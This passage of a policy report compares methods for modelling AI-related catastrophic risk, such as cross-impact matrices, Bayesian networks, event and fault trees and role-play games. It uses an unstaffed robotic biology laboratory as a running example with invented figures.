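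None of the Centre's factors concerns robots or laboratories. Biology appears mainly in the guardrails factor, which also covers cyberattacks and political persuasion. An analysis built for the laboratory would do better, but it would only show that AI control and an unstaffed building can occur together, not how likely or dangerous that combination is.

### A few uncertainties on a scale

Another approach describes each future by its position on a few scales. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses six, each running from 1 to 5: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. Whole-number scores allow 15,625 profiles, from which the office developed five stories.

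The office had made an earlier set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It used five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. The team cut these to 13 by testing the outcomes against each other, and the experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. This is a reasonable way to choose material for a workshop, but it doesn't show how likely each future is, which the office considers outside the scope of its work.

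None of the five stories describes a robotic biology laboratory. In "Open Frontier", malicious actors could exploit the scientific abilities of downloadable models, but robots do only repetitive tasks in controlled settings such as factories. In "Take-Off", robots handle complex tasks in changing surroundings, but notable developers have stopped releasing downloadable models. No story combines frontier models that anyone can download with highly capable robots. A laboratory is also a controlled setting, though, so the robots in "Open Frontier" might be capable enough to work in one.

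The scenarios are more useful for testing a policy. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* reports a proposal for cloud laboratories to check their customers' identities and form a security consortium, as gene synthesis companies have done. In "Open Frontier", the consortium couldn't rely on AI companies to report suspicious users, because customers could run the models themselves. In "Take-Off", people almost always approve AI recommendations they struggle to understand, so a human check could become a formality. A regulator could fix both weaknesses without knowing how likely either scenario is.

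### Single narratives

A single narrative follows one path in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, written in 2021, is a well-known example for AI. The Centre for Future Generations drew on it when choosing which factors to track.

A narrative about the laboratory might begin with a busy provider that stops staffing the night shift. An AI model sends the robots a wrong volume, a container leaks, and the morning staff find the leak six hours later. Writing this story requires working out who would have noticed the leak and where the alarm would have rung, which filling in a cell of a matrix does not.

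Adding detail to a story also makes it more convincing but less likely. If a narrative has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. If the narrative includes dates, readers can at least score each claim later.

### Role-play games

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) traces serious role-play to wargames developed in Prussia in the late eighteenth century. Cross-impact analysis also began as a game, but its players mostly dealt with cards and dice, while role-players face other people who can bargain, bluff and break promises.

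*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. Sessions lasted about four and a half hours on average. Each turn, teams choose policies and divide up their research effort, sometimes in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. In almost every game, the facilitator offered teams the choice of delaying their most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, and no team took it. If laboratory companies behave the same way, they might abandon a voluntary promise to review every order once a rival stops reviewing its own.

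However, some of the recurring patterns come from the game's rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, and then observed that companies outpaced governments in most games. The three people who supplied the lessons had also designed and run the game, and their written records covered only 17 of the 43 sessions. Many players already worked on AI or were training to do so. The share of games that end badly is therefore not an estimate of the probability of a bad outcome in the real world.

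The game's designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, to provoke the players. The faster pace proved closer to what happened than their own expectations.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend narrower games about specific risks. In a game about the laboratory, two teams could run competing providers while others played a regulator and an AI company. One provider's team might dismiss its reviewers once its rival delivers results in half the time. The analyst wouldn't learn how likely this is, but would have found an event to add to the matrix.

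### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network draws each event as a node, with arrows to it from the events that directly affect it, called its parents. Each node has a table giving the event's probability for every combination of its parents' states. To get the probability of a complete scenario, the program multiplies one entry from each table. If AI help for novices (A) and unreviewed robotic laboratories (R) are the parents of a human-caused epidemic (B), and don't affect each other, the chance that all three occur is:

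P(A, R, B) = P(A) × P(R) × P(B|A, R)

In the next table, A has a 10 per cent chance and R has a 20 per cent chance. The last two columns show alternative tables for B, and all the figures are invented.

| What happens | Chance of this combination | B if A and R compound | B if A and R are substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor R | 72% | 0.25% | 0.23% |
| A only | 8% | 0.50% | 0.70% |
| R only | 18% | 0.30% | 0.39% |
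| Both | 2% | 1.50% | 0.70% |

In both columns, B has an overall chance of 0.30 per cent, which rises to 0.70 if A occurs and to 0.42 if R occurs. The pairwise matrix is therefore the same for both, as it was for the two worlds described earlier. Multiplying its odds ratios gives a risk of about 0.97 per cent with both technologies, which is wrong for both columns.

The four entries show how AI (A) changes the risk added by the laboratory (R). If the technologies compound, the laboratory adds 0.05 percentage points without AI and 1 point with it, twenty times as much. If they are substitutes, it adds 0.16 points without AI and nothing with it.

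The network also avoids the contradictions that analysts have to repair in a matrix. The experts describe each link in only one direction, so any probabilities in the tables give a coherent result. Shared causes are easy to include. For example, cheaper computing can have one arrow to A and another to R, with no arrow between A and R. Jackson and colleagues explain that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the mathematics for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions, such as preventing A.

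The work a network takes depends on how many parents each event has. An event with *k* yes-or-no parents needs 2^*k* entries, which means four for two parents, eight for three and 1,024 for ten. At two minutes per entry, an event with ten parents would take 34 hours. The small matrix on AI and biology is a favourable case for the network. With unscreened DNA synthesisers (M) as a third parent of B, the network needs 11 numbers, while the matrix needs 16 if the experts fill in every cell.

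A common shortcut, the "noisy OR", needs only one number for each parent, and often one more for causes outside the model. It assumes that each parent has a separate chance of causing the event, which leaves out the interaction that the analyst wanted to measure. Applied to the compounding column, it would estimate the risk with both technologies at 0.55 per cent instead of 1.50.

Standard networks also cannot contain loops, such as the one from AI to robots to chips and back to AI, because the program would have no probability to calculate first. As with a matrix, modelers can avoid the loop by treating the same event in different years as separate events, but every extra year needs more tables.

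### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what happens next. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of event trees, together with fault trees, to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety. The invented example below follows one branch of a tree for laboratory accidents.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong commands sent to the robots each year | 50 | 100 |
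| The software check misses the error | 10% | 5% |
| Nobody is there to stop the run | 30% | 60% |
| Containment fails | 2% | 2% |
| **Expected releases each year** | **0.03** | **0.06** |

The tree shows why AI doubles the risk. The laboratory runs more experiments and so makes more errors, but better checking offsets the increase in errors. The whole increase in risk comes from leaving the robots unattended, so a rule that kept staffing at its old level would bring the risk back to 0.03. Nobody could work this out from a matrix cell that recorded only the doubling.

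A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. It joins causes with AND where all are necessary and OR where any one is enough. Suppose a software filter misses 5 per cent of dangerous orders, a human reviewer misses 20 per cent, and an order gets through only if both miss it. If the two kinds of miss are unrelated, 1 per cent of dangerous orders get through. Removing the reviewer raises that to 5 per cent. Replacing the reviewer with an AI that also misses 20 per cent might be no better than having no reviewer, because the orders that fool the filter might fool the AI too.

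Trees suit machines that fail in well-known ways. Jackson and colleagues doubt that this is true of general-purpose AI, which works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

### Estimating AI's effect at each step

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine trees with a Bayesian network in a six-step procedure:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk.
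2. Break each into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success at each stage and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities without AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, usually benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if AI could do the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Draw values repeatedly from the experts' ranges and combine them into a distribution of possible harm.

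The method has been tested mostly on cyberattacks. In one check, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer, and spotting a planted error is easier than estimating the right number. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied the method to a set of attacks and, according to Jackson and colleagues, found that AI increased the risk across attack types but for different reasons, such as new abilities in some and faster work in others.

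Risks from biology have proved harder to quantify. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to use the same structure to set common danger thresholds for AI companies. They produced illustrative figures for cyberattacks but concluded that the evidence on biology was too limited to support any. GovAI's epidemic model, described earlier, does give figures for biology, but it has no step for a robotic laboratory.

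Finding a good indicator for that step would be difficult too. Two models already get perfect scores on the robot-programming task from Liu and colleagues, which otherwise looks suitable. Murray and colleagues reject benchmarks that the best models have nearly mastered, because the scores no longer distinguish good models from better ones. The benchmark in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) is more promising. It checks whether a biologist's intention is preserved from the written plan through to the experiment, and the paper reports that existing AI agents still fall short of truly autonomous laboratory work. Like other tests of agents working alone, though, the benchmark doesn't measure uplift.

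The method also requires experts with a rare combination of knowledge, who can need up to a month of part-time work to build one model. Murray and colleagues warn that it probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses (epidemics are an example), and they recommend modelling those risks separately.

### What risk modellers have not solved

Jackson and colleagues' workshop produced a list of open problems. One is that nobody agrees which structure suits which AI risk, so two groups that modelled the same laboratory might struggle to compare their results. Cybersecurity modellers share a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, MITRE ATT&CK, but biology has no equivalent.

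Most risk models also treat their quantities as independent, although an AI that is good at one step of a task is probably good at the others. Suppose a project has three steps, and AI is equally likely to turn out strong or weak. Strong AI succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time and weak AI 10 per cent. Each step then has an average success rate of 50 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5 per cent for the project. The true figure is 36.5 per cent, almost three times as high. Experts can avoid this error by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded, as Murray and colleagues ask them to, but they have to remember to do it every time.

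Most models also describe a single moment, even though laboratories' defences and attackers' plans change over time. Because a model covers only some of the possible scenarios, its total may be a lower limit on the risk. This matters little when comparing two safeguards, but a great deal to a company that wants to show its laboratory is safe. Adding detail doesn't necessarily help, since dividing a scenario into smaller steps requires data that often don't exist, and the result can look more precise than it is.

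Some of the problems are institutional. Participants thought no organisation should both provide services to an AI developer and audit it. They also suggested legal protection for people who disclose a danger before anyone has fixed it, because otherwise companies have a reason to keep quiet.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Interactions | Loops | Probabilities | Effort | Transparency | Evidence of accuracy |
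|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-impact matrix | Pairs, unless the analyst adds triples | Only with separate periods | Yes | *n*² − *n* pairwise questions and *n* initial ones | Entries are visible, but combined effects are hard to trace | No published test found |
| Morphological analysis | Which conditions can coexist | No | No | One judgement for each pair of conditions | Good if the analyst publishes every exclusion | No forecasts to score |
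| Scenario scales | Described in words | Described in words | No | Workshops with dozens of experts | Final choice rests on judgement | Few forecasts to score |
| Single narrative | Detailed, on one path | Described in words | No | One author can do it | Steps are visible, rejected paths are not | Readers can score dated claims |
| Role-play | Come from players' choices | Yes, over several turns | No | Hours to play, longer to design | Depends on the facilitator's records | Mostly facilitators' impressions |
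| Bayesian network | Any combination of parents | Only with separate periods | Yes | 2^*k* entries for *k* parents | High while the tables are small | Established in fields such as medical diagnosis, untested for AI catastrophes |
| Event and fault trees | AND and OR, but shared causes are easy to miss | No | Yes | Modest if the failures are known | High | Long use in nuclear power and aerospace, little for AI |
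| Quantitative AI risk modelling | Between steps, with many links left out | No | Yes, with ranges | Up to a month of part-time expert work per model | High if the modellers publish their assumptions | Partial checks on cyberattacks |

For the robotic laboratory, an event tree is the best choice when engineers know how accidents happen and want to know which safeguard to strengthen. A Bayesian network is better when a few developments might compound, as A and R might. Quantitative risk modelling is worth the effort when a company or regulator needs to compare estimated harm with a limit and there is enough evidence for each step.

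The methods that don't use probabilities suit earlier stages of the work. Morphological analysis helps when a team suspects it has overlooked a kind of future, and scenario scales help a government test one policy in several futures. Role-play is the best of these for studying how competitors or regulators might react to each other. A narrative is useful when the order and timing of events matter, or when decision-makers need to picture a danger before they will plan for it.

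Cross-impact analysis fits between these two groups. It is a sensible choice when there are too many events for full probability tables and experts can judge most of the links by considering two events at a time. If the experts know only the direction and rough strength of the links, cross-impact balances may be more suitable.

A matrix can also help an analyst decide where to build a network. An analyst with ten events could ask experts for all 90 pairwise effects, pick the three events with the largest effects on the epidemic, and then ask for the eight entries in the epidemic's table. At two minutes per answer, the pairwise effects take three hours and the table takes another 16 minutes. This approach can miss two technologies that are harmless alone but dangerous together, because their pairwise effects may be small, so the analyst should also ask the experts to name any such pairs.

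Another way to combine a matrix and a tree is to use the matrix for competition and regulation, which engineers find hard to put in a tree, and the tree for the physical accident. In the accident example, the expected number of releases a year with AI is 0.06 if the robots run unattended and 0.03 if staffing stays at its old level. If a matrix of business and regulatory events gave unattended running a 40 per cent chance, the combined estimate would be 0.042 releases a year.

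Workshop participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models rather than one. Jackson and colleagues argue that two models can give very different totals and still be useful if they rank the safeguards in the same order. If a matrix and a network built from the same experts' answers ranked the safeguards differently, the analyst would know which missing entry to ask about next.
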